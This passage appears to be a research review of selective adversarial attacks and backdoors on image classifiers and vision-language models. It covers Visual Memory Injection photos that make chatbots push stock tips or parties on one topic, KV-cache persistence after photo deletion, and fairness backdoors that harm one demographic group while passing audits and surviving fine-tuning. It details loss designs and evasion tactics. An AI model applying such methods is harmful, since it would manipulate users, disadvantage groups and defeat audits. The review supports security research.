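Both KAIST methods need pictures from the target and non-target classes. Gupta, Sinha and colleagues (2019), in *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, need only the network's weights. They remove the nonlinear steps from the network, which reduces it to one large matrix. Each row uⱼ of the matrix lists how strongly each pixel value affects the score of class j. With K classes and a noise limit ε, the perturbation against class j is

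$$\delta_j=\varepsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\Big(\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i\neq j}u_i\;-\;u_j\Big)$$

The violin perturbation darkens a pixel by ε if brightening that pixel would raise the "violin" score more than it would raise the average score of the other classes. Otherwise, it brightens the pixel by ε. The calculation takes seconds because it requires no search.

On ImageNet, the perturbations changed between 34% and 52% of predictions, depending on the network. The method loses most of its strength by ignoring the nonlinear steps. On VGG-16, an attack tailored to each picture changed 99.4% of predictions. Aiming at the average of the other classes instead of the nearest one lowered this only to 96.2%, but using the linear version of the network lowered it to 46.0%.

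Gupta and colleagues give each picture the perturbation made for its true class, so the attacker has to know that class in advance. They note that an attacker could instead add one class's perturbation to every picture so that the network stops giving that label, for example to get explicit pictures past a filter. This alternative fits the definition of a selective attack more closely, but nothing in the formula limits the damage to other classes, and Gupta and colleagues report no figures for that damage. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless list the method in their survey as a way to make class-discriminative perturbations.

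The results help explain why some classes are easier to single out than others. On VGG-16, the attack's success rate was below 20% for 77 classes and above 80% for 37. The same classes tended to be vulnerable on ResNet-18, where a class's rate differed from its VGG-16 rate by only 11 percentage points on average. This suggests that something about the classes themselves, or the pictures in them, makes them easy or hard to attack. Zhang and colleagues' results show a similar pattern. Of the five groups they tested, the attack was least selective for the space objects on all four networks.

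Gupta and colleagues also found that random noise changes 8–10% of predictions. Some of the damage that the KAIST perturbations do to non-target classes may therefore be damage that any noise of that strength would do. If so, no choice of loss would remove it entirely. The figures are hard to compare exactly because Gupta and colleagues used a lower noise limit on ImageNet and counted every changed prediction, including those that were already wrong.

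### Tests on newer image models

The KAIST studies used only convolutional networks of types introduced between 2014 and 2018. Many current image models are vision transformers, which divide a picture into small squares and use a mechanism called attention to relate them to each other.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, attacked a vision transformer trained on microscope images of tissue. A simple classifier used the model's output to sort bowel-tissue images into nine classes, such as fat, muscle and tumour. Wang and colleagues computed one perturbation for each class, with a noise limit of 20. Accuracy fell from 97.4% to 1.4% on the images used to compute the perturbations and to 29.8% on new images. The higher accuracy on new images shows considerable overfitting, but the perturbations still fooled the classifier on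 most of them.

Wang and colleagues say that each perturbation's design gives it "little effect" on other tissue classes, but they don't give a figure for this in the text. The claim is surprising because the search uses only images from the target class and has no preservation loss. In *CD-UAP*, a search of that kind lowered accuracy on the other classes by 53.7 points, nearly as much as on the target classes. Perturbations for tissue images may behave differently, perhaps because the classes look less alike to the model, but the claim needs a table showing the effect of each perturbation on all nine classes.

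As in the work of Gupta and colleagues, the attacker already knows the class, here from the patient's diagnosis, and adds the matching perturbation. The experiment therefore shows that a vision transformer is vulnerable to a fixed pattern made for one class, but not that an attacker could add the pattern to every patient's images and change the results for only one diagnosis.

Other recent work focuses on attacks that transfer between models. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) describes universal perturbations designed to transfer across models, datasets and tasks. They target CLIP, a family of models that match pictures with text. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) uses CLIP to compute universal perturbations that push pictures towards a chosen wrong class. Neither attack is designed to spare particular source classes.

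As of December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated either KAIST experiment on a vision transformer or a CLIP model with a separate loss for the classes to preserve. Testing a CLIP model would be especially informative because it has no fixed list of classes. Its user supplies the possible labels as text, so an attacker targeting only aircraft would have to preserve the model's answers for labels the attacker had never seen.

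## Images that change a model's answers on one topic only

In the attacks on speech recognisers, street-scene models and image classifiers, whether the trigger acted depended on a property of the recording or picture that carried it. A vision-language model takes both a picture and a question, so an attacker can hide the trigger in the picture and make its effect depend on the question.

### How a picture stays in a conversation

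A vision-language model converts the image into a series of vectors, called visual tokens, and places them in the same sequence as the words of the user's question. As the model generates each token of its answer, attention lets it use every earlier token, weighting some more heavily than others.

Visual tokens normally stay in the sequence as the conversation grows. If a user uploads a photo to ask where it was taken, its tokens are still there when the user asks about the stock market twenty questions later. An ordinary photo should have little influence on that answer, but an attacker can alter the photo so that it strongly influences the answer.

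Dobre, Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV-Cache*, confirmed that Schlarmann and Hein's attack depends on the model attending to the altered photo when it answers a question about the chosen topic. When they blocked this attention just as the question arrived, the model never gave the planted answer, and its other answers stayed normal.

### An earlier attack with a trigger word

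In *Test-Time Backdoor Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, Lu, Pang and colleagues (2024) computed one perturbation for all pictures that makes the model give a planted answer whenever the question contains a chosen word. Their objective gives equal weight to producing the planted answer when the word is present and the model's usual answer when it is absent.

The table shows some of their results for LLaVA-1.5. They computed the perturbations on 40 picture-question pairs and tested them on 200 others. The last column measures how closely answers to questions without the word match the expected ones, from 0 to 100.

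| Form of the perturbation | Planted answer, with the word | Match with expected answer, without the word |
|---|---|---|
| Noise over the whole picture, limit of 32 | 52.5% | 65.4 |
| Small patches in the four corners | 3.0% | 80.2 |
| Larger patches in the four corners | 87.5% | 68.8 |
| Narrow border | 89.5% | 73.1 |

The small patches almost never produced the planted answer, but the match was only 80.2, so much of the shortfall from 100 may be unrelated to whether the attack succeeds. The border attack produced the planted answer nine times out of ten, and its match was only seven points lower.

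Lu and colleagues imagine someone sticking the pattern onto a robot's camera and later saying the trigger word. A rare word suits an attacker who talks to the model, because ordinary users are unlikely to say it by accident. A topic is harder to use as a trigger, because people can raise it in many different words and it has no clear boundary with related topics.

### Visual Memory Injection

In Schlarmann and Hein's Visual Memory Injection, the victim is a user who downloads an attractive photo that the attacker has altered and posted online, then shows it to a chatbot. The attacker doesn't know what the user will discuss before the chosen topic comes up, or how long the conversation will last.

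Write x for the photo, δ for the perturbation, a for an ordinary question with normal answer y_a, and t for the topic question with planted answer y_t. The conversation before turn k is c_k. The attacker looks for the δ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; -\log P\big(y_a\mid x+\delta,\,a\big)\;-\;\log P\big(y_t\mid x+\delta,\,c_k,\,t\big)$$

with no pixel value changing by more than 8 on the 0–255 scale. The first term preserves normal behaviour and the second plants the message.

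For landmark photos, the ordinary question is where the place is, and the normal answer is its correct name and location. For everyday photos, the ordinary question is a request for a caption, and the normal answer is the model's caption for the unaltered photo.

The preservation term therefore covers a single question about the photo, asked at the start. The conversation c_k also contains questions on unrelated subjects, but the search treats the replies as fixed text. It doesn't penalise a perturbation that would have changed those replies, so normal behaviour on every other subject has to generalise from that one question about the photo.

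Dobre and colleagues found that this is not always enough in their own extension of the attack. An automated judge compared the model's ordinary replies with those of the unattacked model. When the planted message was about phones, the average score was 0.46 out of 1. A version with extra loss terms for the ordinary replies averaged 0.92.

Schlarmann and Hein also vary the length of c_k during the search. The topic question starts as the second turn, right after the ordinary one. Every five steps, the search adds another exchange between the two, until the topic question is the eighth turn, then returns to the shortest conversation. A 2,000-step search goes through the seven lengths about 57 times. A perturbation that worked at only one distance from the photo would score badly at the others.

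### How they tested it

The experiment used three models with public weights, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, and two sets of 20 photos. With the landmark photos, the planted messages told users to buy GameStop stock or to vote for an invented "National Freedom Party". With the everyday photos, they recommended a Motorola phone or a nonexistent "Apple iCar".

The test conversations had up to 27 turns, with as many as 25 unrelated questions between the question about the photo and the question about the topic. One set of 25 questions included six that the search had used. The other two sets were new, one on mixed subjects and one about planning a holiday. The model wrote all its replies during the test, so the attack had to work in conversations the attacker had not seen.

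An attack counted as successful only if the answer to the topic question contained the planted message, without a competing recommendation or a refusal, and no earlier answer contained any of the message's keywords. This measure combines the success rate and the false-positive rate, and it is strict because one leaked keyword makes the whole conversation a failure. If each of 25 earlier answers had an independent 1% chance of leaking a keyword, 22% of conversations would fail for that reason alone.

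However, in the test that separated the two kinds of failure, the share of conversations with a leak hardly changed with length. Leaks were therefore not independent, and images that leaked their message did so early. An attacker could probably find such images with a short trial and discard them.

Four people checked a sample of 56 answers. They agreed with the keyword measure every time and judged 95.2% of the ordinary answers helpful. But the sample came only from conversations that the measure had counted as successes, so it doesn't show how good the ordinary answers were in the other conversations.

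Some ordinary answers would also have looked odd to a user. When a user asked an attacked Qwen2.5-VL how to organise an email inbox, its answer began with a remark that the picture was no use for that. When asked about European holidays, it recommended the city in the photo. Both answers passed the keyword check because neither contained a keyword.

### Success by model and topic

Schlarmann and Hein plot their success rates against conversation length and report that every combination of model and topic produced some successes, even in conversations of more than 10,000 tokens. Qwen3-VL was generally harder to attack than the older Qwen2.5-VL, and LLaVA-OneVision was usually the easiest. With 20 photos per topic, each photo accounts for five percentage points, and a measured rate of 50% has a standard error of about 11 points, so small differences between the models could easily be due to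 chance.

Dobre and colleagues report that their extended attack on Qwen3-VL succeeded about 80–90% of the time for stocks and political parties and about 40–60% for cars and phones. Stocks and political parties were always paired with landmark photos, and cars and phones with everyday photos, so the gap may come from the photos, or from the ordinary question that accompanied them, rather than from the topics.

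The unattacked model normally declines these questions, for example by replying that it can't recommend stocks. The perturbation therefore has to prevent the refusal as well as produce the attacker's message. The attacked model often makes up reasons to support that message. One praised the nonexistent car's safety features, and another claimed to have bought some GameStop stock that day.

An average over 20 photos also understates what an attacker could achieve. If ten of 30 altered photos work, the attacker can test them all in advance and post only those ten. In the attacks on speech models, the attacker could not choose the recordings, because the speakers supplied them.

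Companies already try to influence chatbots by simpler means. According to The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads*, Microsoft security researchers found dozens of companies using such buttons to insert hidden instructions into an assistant's memory and skew its recommendations. A filter can read those instructions because they are text, whereas an altered photo contains no instruction for it to find.

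### Leaving out parts of the method

To see what each part of the method adds, Schlarmann and Hein compared four versions on Qwen3-VL with the stock message.

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Planted answer only | Fails almost completely after the first turn |
| Plus the normal-answer term | Better in very short conversations |
| Plus a fixed conversation of eight turns | Considerably better at all lengths |
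| Plus varying conversation length (full method) | Best, especially after several turns |

The first two rows show the effect of the normal-answer term. Without it, the image sometimes produced the planted answer on topic but leaked the message into other answers more often than any other version. Adding the term greatly reduced the leaks but did not make the attack last. Varying the conversations made it last, and the full method leaked about as rarely as the version with a fixed conversation.

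No version kept the varied conversations and dropped only the normal-answer term. The many normal replies in those conversations might discourage leaks somewhat on their own, so the comparison doesn't show how much the full method still needs the term.

The attack did worse on the holiday questions when the search ran for 8,000 steps instead of 2,000, which suggests that it had begun to overfit the conversations used in the search.

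### Where the topic ends

The search uses one wording of the topic question, and the attacker cannot directly control which other questions trigger the message. When Schlarmann and Hein tested three rewordings of each topic question, and rewordings of the ordinary question about the photo, the attack succeeded only slightly less often.

This is better than the results in *Attention Hijacking* might suggest. In that paper, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied images meant to produce the same answer to any question. They first tested a standard attack, which computes the image for one question and has no preservation term. The table shows how often the model gave exactly the planted answer.

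| Model | Same question | Reworded question | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69.2% | 52.0% | 23.8% |
| InternVL-2.5 | 92.8% | 34.1% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 26.8% | 12.2% | 1.6% |

An image computed for one question is therefore already selective by accident. However, it is too narrow to be useful, because it fails on most rewordings of the question on two of the three models. Visual Memory Injection needs an image that works on the rewordings but not on other topics. Its better result may come partly from its more lenient keyword measure and partly from the varied conversations, but neither team tested this.

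Wang and colleagues noticed that when an image kept working on a new question, the model paid more attention to the image than to the question while writing its answer. They added a loss term to force this pattern. For one planted answer on InternVL-2.5, the term raised their method's success rate on unrelated questions from 14.0% to 99.6%. An image meant for one topic can't draw attention away from the question to that extent, because the question still has to determine whether the planted answer appears.

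Questions close to the target topic are the hardest to leave unaffected. The test conversations include a few, such as what to consider when buying a used car, how ranked-choice voting works and how compound interest works. A planted car recommendation in the answer about used cars would have counted as a leak. Schlarmann and Hein don't report results for individual questions, so it's unclear how often the message appeared in answers to such questions, or whether a user deciding between saving and investing would be told about GameStop.

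### Other models and deleted photos

Schlarmann and Hein reused images computed on Qwen3-VL against two models that other developers had fine-tuned from it, one for Southeast Asian languages and one for medicine. Success rates for the stock message were similar to those on Qwen3-VL. A private product built on a public model can therefore inherit the model's weakness, as a speech product can from a public encoder. Attacking a model unrelated to any public model remains an open problem. All the tests used conversations with only one image.

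Removing old pictures from the conversation stops the original attack, but Dobre and colleagues found a way around this defense. To save computation, a model keeps a key-value cache of intermediate results for each token it has processed. Many systems delete a picture but keep these results, and the results for tokens processed while the picture was still in the conversation may carry traces of it.

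Dobre and colleagues computed perturbations while blocking the model's access to the photo before the topic question arrived. The photo could then affect the planted answer only through the cached results of the turns in between. The success rates of 80–90% and 40–60% come from these tests, some of which blocked the photo right after the first answer.

They also swapped the cache while keeping the text of the conversation the same. The attack worked only with a cache computed from the altured photo, so the effect did not come from the wording of the earlier replies. This suggests that a system would have to recompute the cache from the text to complete the deletion, which would take some time and memory.

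### Protecting a photo from intrusive questions

The same design can protect the privacy of the person in a photo. In *Answer It or Not?*, Bai, Ren and colleagues (2026) alter a photo so that a model replies "Unknown" to questions that invade someone's privacy, such as how old a woman is, but still answers harmless ones, such as whether there is a building. The private questions are the target group. Each altered photo, which they call a Prompt-Adapted adversarial image, has its own perturbation with a pixel limit of 16.

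Most steps of the search make "Unknown" a more likely answer to a private question. Every ninth step is followed by one that brings the answer to a harmless question back towards the original. The search also shifts the private question's internal representation in the direction that makes "Unknown" less likely, so that the perturbation has to work on a wider range of questions. A small classifier rejects any shift that would stop the question from counting as private.

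Bai and colleagues used 200 photos covering 24 kinds of private information, including faces, addresses and medicines. They wrote ten private questions for each kind with GPT-4o's help and took 190 harmless questions from earlier work. The search used a fifth of the private questions and about ten of the harmless ones, while the test used all the questions. An answer to a harmless question counted as preserved if its similarity to the original answer scored above 0.9.

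The table compares the method on the model BLIP-2 with two existing attacks designed to work across many questions.

| Method | Private questions answered "Unknown" | Harmless answers preserved |
|---|---|---|
| CroPA, computed on private questions | 91.3% | 55.3% |
| CroPA, computed on both kinds | 93.8% | 43.1% |
| Multi-P, computed on private questions | 84.0% | 82.0% |
| Prompt-Adapted | 93.0% | 92.4% |

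Multi-P has no term for harmless questions but still preserved 82.0% of the answers to them, another case of accidental selectivity. The Prompt-Adapted method improved on Multi-P by about ten points in each column. The balance between the two kinds of step has much the same effect as α. With equal numbers of each, the method preserved 95.5% of harmless answers but blocked only 80.6% of private ones.

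A perturbation computed for LLaVA-1.5 blocked 98.3% of private questions on that model but preserved only 77.6% of harmless answers, so the figure of over 90% for both applies to BLIP-2. The similarity threshold of 0.9, which Bai and colleagues call exceptionally strict because good machine translations often score lower, may also be more lenient than it looks. Many of the harmless questions have one-word answers, and changing "yes" to "no" matters more than the similarity score might suggest.

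Some questions on the harmless list are similar to those on the private list. One private question is how many people's faces are visible, and one harmless question is how many people the image shows. The harmless list also includes a question about the socioeconomic context of the scene, which many people would consider intrusive. Someone could try to learn private details through such questions, but an informative answer to them counts as a success in the experiment.

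### Would the protection survive a change of model?

The owner of a photo can't control which model a stranger will use, so Bai and colleagues tested whether perturbations computed on BLIP-2 also work on three other models. In this test, a private question counts as blocked if the answer changes at all, even to a wrong guess.

| Model shown the photo | Private answers changed | Harmless answers preserved |
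|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 (used in the search) | 93.1% | 92.4% |
| InstructBLIP | 53.8% | 98.0% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 37.3% | 86.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 10.4% | 96.8% |

The perturbation computed for BLIP-2 hardly affects LLaVA-1.5, which gave its original answer to nine in ten private questions, although a perturbation computed for LLaVA-1.5 itself works almost every time. InstructBLIP, which connects images to its language model with the same kind of module as BLIP-2, changed more of its answers but answered "Unknown" only 9.6% of the time. Of five standard techniques for improving transfer, the best raised this rate to 17.3%, and three lowered it.

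Bai and colleagues report an average of 63.8% over both columns for the three unfamiliar models, the highest among the methods they compared. An unaltered photo would earn most of that score, averaging 50%, because it would change no private answers and preserve all the harmless ones.

Simple edits to the photo weaken the protection even on BLIP-2. Rotation cut the share of "Unknown" answers from 93.0% to 62.0%, and milder changes, such as added noise or altered brightness, cut it to between 80% and 82%. Someone who wants the information can try several edits and models, and needs only one attempt to succeed.

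An attacker who plants a stock tip can choose a popular model, test the photo on it and accept that it does nothing on others. A protective perturbation has to work on whichever model the snoop uses, including models released after the photo went online, when the owner can no longer change the copies. All four models in this experiment date from 2023. The protection might carry over to retrained versions of the same model, as Visual Memory Injection did, but based on these results, the photo's owner has little reason to rely on it against other models.

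## Backdoors that harm one demographic group

A backdoor can make a model's mistakes depend on the people an input concerns, much as Visual Memory Injection makes them depend on the topic of a question. In *BadFair* and similar attacks, the model errs only when an input contains an added trigger and belongs to a chosen group. If that group is women, the model responds normally to a woman's photo without the trigger and to a man's photo with it.

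An ordinary fairness test compares a model's results across groups on normal data. That data doesn't contain the trigger, so it never activates the hidden rule.

### Source-specific backdoors

Researchers first built backdoors that combine a trigger with a condition on the input using image classes instead of groups of people. Unlike a conventional backdoor, a source-specific backdoor, which Gao and colleagues call class-specific, works only on images from chosen source classes. *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a face recognition system that mistakes a crooked system administrator for the CEO when the administrator wears the trigger, but still recognises anyone else who wears it.

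An attacker can't confine a backdoor to one class just by poisoning pictures from that class. Tang and colleagues put a small box on 200 pictures from one class of traffic sign, labelled them as another class and trained a network on the whole dataset. The network then misclassified 99.6% of source-class signs that carried the box, but also 54.6% of signs with the box across all 43 classes. When they put the box on random images outside every class, the network assigned at least 98.7% to the attacker's class. It had learned to respond to the box alone, since the training data included no pictures that had the box and a different label.

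Attackers can confine a backdoor largely to one source class by adding cover images, which are pictures from other classes that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. With poisoned pictures making up 2% of the training set and no cover images, earlier results suggest that the box used as a trigger would have fooled the network on about 60% of all signs. Adding cover images equal to 0.1% of the training set, or about 40 pictures, reduced the success rate outside the source class to 12.1%. With 0.7%, the rate fell to 4.7%, and then it levelled off. The success rate on the source class stayed between 96% and 98%, so selectivity lowered it by only two or three percentage points.

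The tradeoff can be worse. In *CASSOCK*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2022) built a standard source-specific backdoor for the same traffic signs, with a success rate of 93.4% and a false-positive rate of 15.1%. On CIFAR-10, the rates were 92.8% and 13.7%. They then made the trigger fainter in the poisoned images than in the cover images, and used it at full strength in the test. This teaches the network to react to even a weak trigger in the source class and to ignore even a strong one in other classes. On CIFAR-10, this change raised the success rate to 95.3% and cut the false-positive rate to 1.5%.

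### From classes to groups

A backdoor aimed at a demographic group usually relies on an attribute the model doesn't have to output, as in the gender attack on Qwen2-Audio. *Un-Fair Trojan* (2022), an early attempt, used a backdoor to attack fairness in federated learning, where many participants jointly train one model.

In *BadFair*'s toxic-comment experiment, the target group is comments about Jewish people, and the attacker wants the toxic ones to be classified as harmless. Xue and colleagues compared four ways of tampering with 15% of the training data, using the language model RoBERTa. The accuracy gap is the difference in accuracy between the target group and the other group when every comment carries the trigger.

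| What the attacker does | Success rate | False-positive rate | Accuracy gap with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisons all groups alike | 98.1% | 97.9% | 0.4 points |
| Poisons only the target group | 97.6% | 97.4% | 1.5 points |
| Also adds correctly labelled comments with the trigger from other groups | 79.5% | 24.4% | 25.6 points |
| Also optimises the trigger | 91.1% | 21.8% | 45.5 points |

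Poisoning only the target group's comments barely changes who is affected, for the same reason as with the traffic signs. The correctly labelled comments serve the same purpose as the preservation loss in an attack on a frozen model. Because the trigger now appears with both labels, the classifier has to take the group into account. But these comments also weaken the link between the trigger and the label "harmless", which lowers the success rate by 18 points.

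Xue and colleagues recovered about 12 of the 18 lost points by searching for better trigger words on a substitute model, using one loss function for the poisoned comments and another for the correctly labelled ones. This also slightly reduced the false-positive rate.

The 91.1% figure comes from a substitute of the same type as the model under attack, although the attacker supposedly doesn't know that type. With two other substitutes, the success rates were 84.8% and 86.6%, and the false-positive rates were 26.9% and 23.6%. These are fairer estimates of what such an attacker could achieve. The false-positive rate may include ordinary mistakes, since a classifier without the backdoor gets about 11% of comments wrong.

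In other tests, Xue and colleagues tried to make models classify sentences about women as negative in tone and news about Asia as sports news. On Llama-3, the success rate was 84.1% for gender and 95.3% for region, with false-positive rates of 24.3% and 9.2%. The regional attack was more selective, perhaps because they defined the group by a list of keywords, mostly names of countries, leaders and places. The model only has to detect the trigger and one of those words, which is much simpler than inferring an attribute that the text doesn't state.

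### Why fairness tests find nothing

Xue and colleagues ran standard fairness tests on the toxicity classifier, using inputs without the trigger. They compared it with an untampered classifier and with one corrupted by an older attack, which relabels the target group's training examples and uses no trigger.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Accuracy gap | Gap in how often it gives the positive label | Gap in true positive rate |
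|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untampered | 89.3% | 2.7 points | 14.3 points | 7.4 points |
| *BadFair* | 88.4% | 3.2 points | 18.5 points | 8.2 points |
| Relabelling without a trigger | 71.2% | 75.8 points | 35.2 points | 57.9 points |

The tests easily expose the older attack, but the backdoored classifier looks almost normal. Its gap in positive labels is four points wider than that of an untampered classifier trained on the same data. Someone with both classifiers might notice the difference, but an auditor normally has only one model to examine. A larger test set would measure the small gaps more precisely but would not reveal the large one, which appears only with the trigger. Most general backdoor detectors also miss this backdoor, because they search for a trigger that works on every input.

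The correctly labelled examples help hide the damage. *FABLE* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) left them out, inserting triggers into harmless comments from one group and relabelling the comments as abusive, to reduce accuracy as well as fairness. In a test on comments grouped by race, a standard classifier's accuracy fell from 73.6% to 65.2%, while the gap between groups in how often it labelled comments abusive grew only from 1.5 to 2.0 points. In a classifier trained to reduce bias, the gap grew from 1.1 to 10.3 points. In both cases, the loss of accuracy would alert an operator to a problem.

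### The same attack on images

The design of *BadFair* comes from *TrojFair*, an earlier attack on image classifiers by Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2023). They tested it on three image datasets, each with a different group attribute. The table gives results for the ResNet-18 network.

| Images | Target group | Attacker's label | Success rate | False-positive rate | Accuracy gap without trigger: clean model, backdoored model | Accuracy gap with trigger |
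|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (FairFace) | Women | Age 0–9 | 97.1% | 22.1% | 1.0, 1.0 points | 49.6 points |
| Skin conditions (Fitzpatrick17k) | People with dark skin | Malignant | 93.6% | 12.4% | 5.0, 4.5 points | 57.6 points |
| Skin conditions (ISIC) | Patients under 20 | A type of skin cancer | 88.9% | 4.3% | 13.1, 13.7 points | 65.7 points |

The steps had much the same effect on faces as on text. Poisoning only women's photos gave a success rate of 99.6% and a false-positive rate of 98.9%. Adding correctly labelled photos of men with the trigger lowered these to 90.4% and 35.3%. Optimising the trigger then raised the success rate to 97.1% and lowered the false-positive rate to 22.1%.

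Without the trigger, the backdoored models are about as fair as the clean ones, though the clean ones aren't always fair. The clean ISIC model already has a 13-point gap between age groups. An auditor might reject it because of that gap, but would find the backdoored version hardly any worse.

The attacker controls only the data, so any network the victim trains on that data can acquire the backdoor. Zheng and colleagues optimised a trigger on ResNet-18 and trained three other networks on the poisoned faces. Success rates stayed around 94%, but false-positive rates rose to about 30%.

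The group condition is useful only if the trigger also reaches people outside the target group. An attacker who wanted to harm women and could choose which photos get the trigger could use a conventional backdoor and add the trigger only to photos of women. But a mark on a clinic's camera would appear in every patient's photo, so the model would have to distinguish women from other patients.

### A backdoor meant to survive fine-tuning

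Companies and hospitals often download a public model and fine-tune it on their own data, sometimes repeatedly, which can overwrite a backdoor. Luo and Shu (2026), in *Anchoring Bias*, designed the Persistent Fairness Backdoor Attack to survive this fine-tuning. They attacked vision-language models with a trigger that combines noise over the whole image and text at the end of the question.

Write x for an image and question, y for the correct answer, y_t for the attacker's answer and θ for the model's weights. The attack minimises

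$$\underset{x}{\text{average}}\big[-\log P_\theta(y\mid x)\big]+\underset{x:\,f(x)=0}{\text{average}}\big[-\log P_\theta(y\mid x\oplus\delta)\big]+\underset{x:\,f(x)=1}{\text{average}}\big[-\log P_\theta(y_t\mid x\oplus\delta)\big]$$

The last two terms are the preservation and attack losses of any selective attack. The first keeps answers correct when there is no trigger.

Luo and Shu argue that a backdoor built only on the model's outputs is fragile, so they also shape the model's internal representations. For each input, they compare the vector at a chosen layer with and without the trigger, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. For the non-target group, the loss is 1 minus the similarity, so the trigger should leave the vector's direction unchanged. For the target group, the loss is the similarity, so the trigger should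 change the direction. If women are the target group and the similarity is 0.9, a man's image adds 0.1 to the loss and a woman's adds 0.9.

A further loss pulls the displaced vectors into a tight cluster. Later training could move scattered vectors in different directions and break up the pattern, but Luo and Shu expect a tight cluster to move together.

The attacker also simulates the victim's fine-tuning before implanting the final backdoor. The attacker fine-tunes the model on a clean task, using separate data from the same field, then adjusts the trigger to work on the changed model, and repeats both steps. This favours triggers based on features that training tends to preserve.

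### What remained after two rounds

All four datasets use gender, recorded as male or female, as the group attribute. The attacker wants women's skin images in HAM10000 and HIBA labelled as melanoma, men's chest X-rays in CheXpert falsely labelled as showing an enlarged heart, and photos of female celebrities in CelebA labelled as "Other".

Luo and Shu split each dataset into three parts, for example by area of the body. They implanted the backdoor on the first part and fine-tuned the model on the second and then the third. For comparison, they adapted *TrojFair* and *BadFair* to the same model, LLaVA-1.5. The table shows the accuracy gap on triggered inputs, with ranges covering three fine-tuning methods.

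| Dataset | Attack | Before fine-tuning | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 | Persistent attack | 49.2 | 28.0–32.6 | 27.6–33.0 |
| HAM10000 | *TrojFair* | 64.3 | 14.1–21.0 | 8.8–10.1 |
| HAM10000 | *BadFair* | 55.7 | 7.8–12.8 | 5.9–7.3 |
| CheXpert | Persistent attack | 22.7 | 16.5–17.2 | 13.7–15.3 |
| CheXpert | *TrojFair* | 34.1 | 4.2–10.8 | 1.0–7.7 |
| CheXpert | *BadFair* | 32.1 | 4.7–6.7 | 1.6–3.6 |

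The older attacks are stronger at first, but their effect fades, falling to single digits in all but one case. On HAM10000, the persistent attack loses a good part of its effect in the first round and hardly any in the second. The accuracy figures for each gender show what changed; these are for LoRA, the most common fine-tuning method.

| Stage | Women: accuracy without and with trigger | Men: accuracy without and with trigger |
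|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 83.9% → 11.3% | 75.6% → 60.5% |
| After one round | 93.3% → 60.6% | 94.0% → 90.7% |
| After two rounds | 96.1% → 62.3% | 95.5% → 93.2% |

Before fine-tuning, the trigger also reduced performance on men by 15 points. Fine-tuning reversed nearly all of that drop but only about half of the drop for women, so the attack became weaker and more selective.

The same effect was larger in DeepSeek-VL, a smaller model. Before fine-tuning, the trigger cut its overall accuracy from 69% to 32%, and the accuracy gap between men and women was only 12 points. After two rounds of fine-tuning, the gap was about 70 points. The published totals imply that the model was then right on about 74% of triggered images of men and 4% of those of women.

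On Qwen2.5-VL, by contrast, the gap after two rounds was 15 to 17 points, but overall accuracy was about 10% with the trigger, compared with 54% without it. This works out to roughly 0% for women and 16% for men, so most answers with the trigger were wrong for both groups.

Without the trigger, LLaVA's gap on HAM10000 after two rounds was between 0.6 and 1.5 points. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 77 images of women and 133 of men, which is small enough that a true gap of several points could easily go unnoticed. With the trigger, the gap was about 31 points, with a standard error of around six. That is precise enough to show that the attack survived, but not to rank the three fine-tuning methods.

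Other models and datasets had wider gaps without the trigger, up to 5.2 points for LLaVA on CheXpert and about 10 for DeepSeek-VL on HAM10000. Luo and Shu don't compare these gaps with those in models that never had a backdoor, so it isn't clear how much of each gap the attack caused. A fairness test run without the trigger might flag such a model but would greatly underestimate the problem.

### How much of the persistence comes from the method

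Removing parts of the attack weakened it, but it still produced a larger gap than *TrojFair*. On HAM10000 with LoRA, the final gap fell from 30.9 points to 18.4 without the rehearsal of fine-tuning and to 24.2 without the losses on internal representations, compared with 8.8 for *TrojFair*.

The form of the trigger mattered more. When Luo and Shu replaced the whole-image noise with a patch, the final gap was 9.5 points, about the same as *TrojFair*'s. With a border around the image, it was 11.2 points. *TrojFair* originally used a patch in its main tests, so if the adapted version did too, much of the persistent attack's advantage could come from its trigger. Testing all the attacks with the same kind of trigger would settle this.

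It is also unclear whether Luo and Shu poisoned the data used for later fine-tuning, and their claim that the backdoor persists depends on that data being clean. They write that they "poison 10% of the training data at each stage". Taken literally, this includes the later fine-tuning, which would refresh the backdoor instead of testing whether it survives. However, their description of the attacker rules out access to the victim's data, and the rapid decline of the older attacks also suggests that the later data was clean.

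The attack was much weaker on patients from another population. With a trigger optimised on HAM10000, the gap on HIBA, a collection of skin images from Argentina, ranged from 4.8 to 12.4 points across two models and three stages. An attacker who misjudges the victim's data could therefore lose most of the effect.

### Replaying old data

Developers often mix some old examples into new training, a practice called replay, so that a model doesn't forget earlier tasks. Luo and Shu found that replay strengthened the attack in their test on HAM10000. The success rate stayed above 98%, and the accuracy gap on triggered images reached 71.3 points after two rounds. They attribute this to replay preserving what the model learned in the first stage, including the backdoor.

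The size of the increase is uncertain. Luo and Shu compare the 71.3 points with 58 to 69 for the other fine-tuning methods, but their main results for the same model and dataset give 28 to 33 for those methods. Replay may therefore have added a few points or more than doubled the gap. The result also depends on whether the replayed data included poisoned examples from the first stage, which would have trained the backdoor into the model again.

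### Two defences

Luo and Shu tested the attack against two defenses, spectral signatures and fine-pruning. Spectral signatures removes training examples whose internal vectors stand out from the rest. Fine-pruning removes some of the network's neurons and then retrains the network.

Spectral signatures lowered the success rate before fine-tuning from 63.7% to 57.7%. By the end of the second round, the success rate had risen to 89.6% and the accuracy gap had grown from 7.7 to 16.1 points. This defence doesn't suit the scenario well because it needs the poisoned training data, which the attacker keeps. A hospital that downloads the finished model has only its own clean data to filter.

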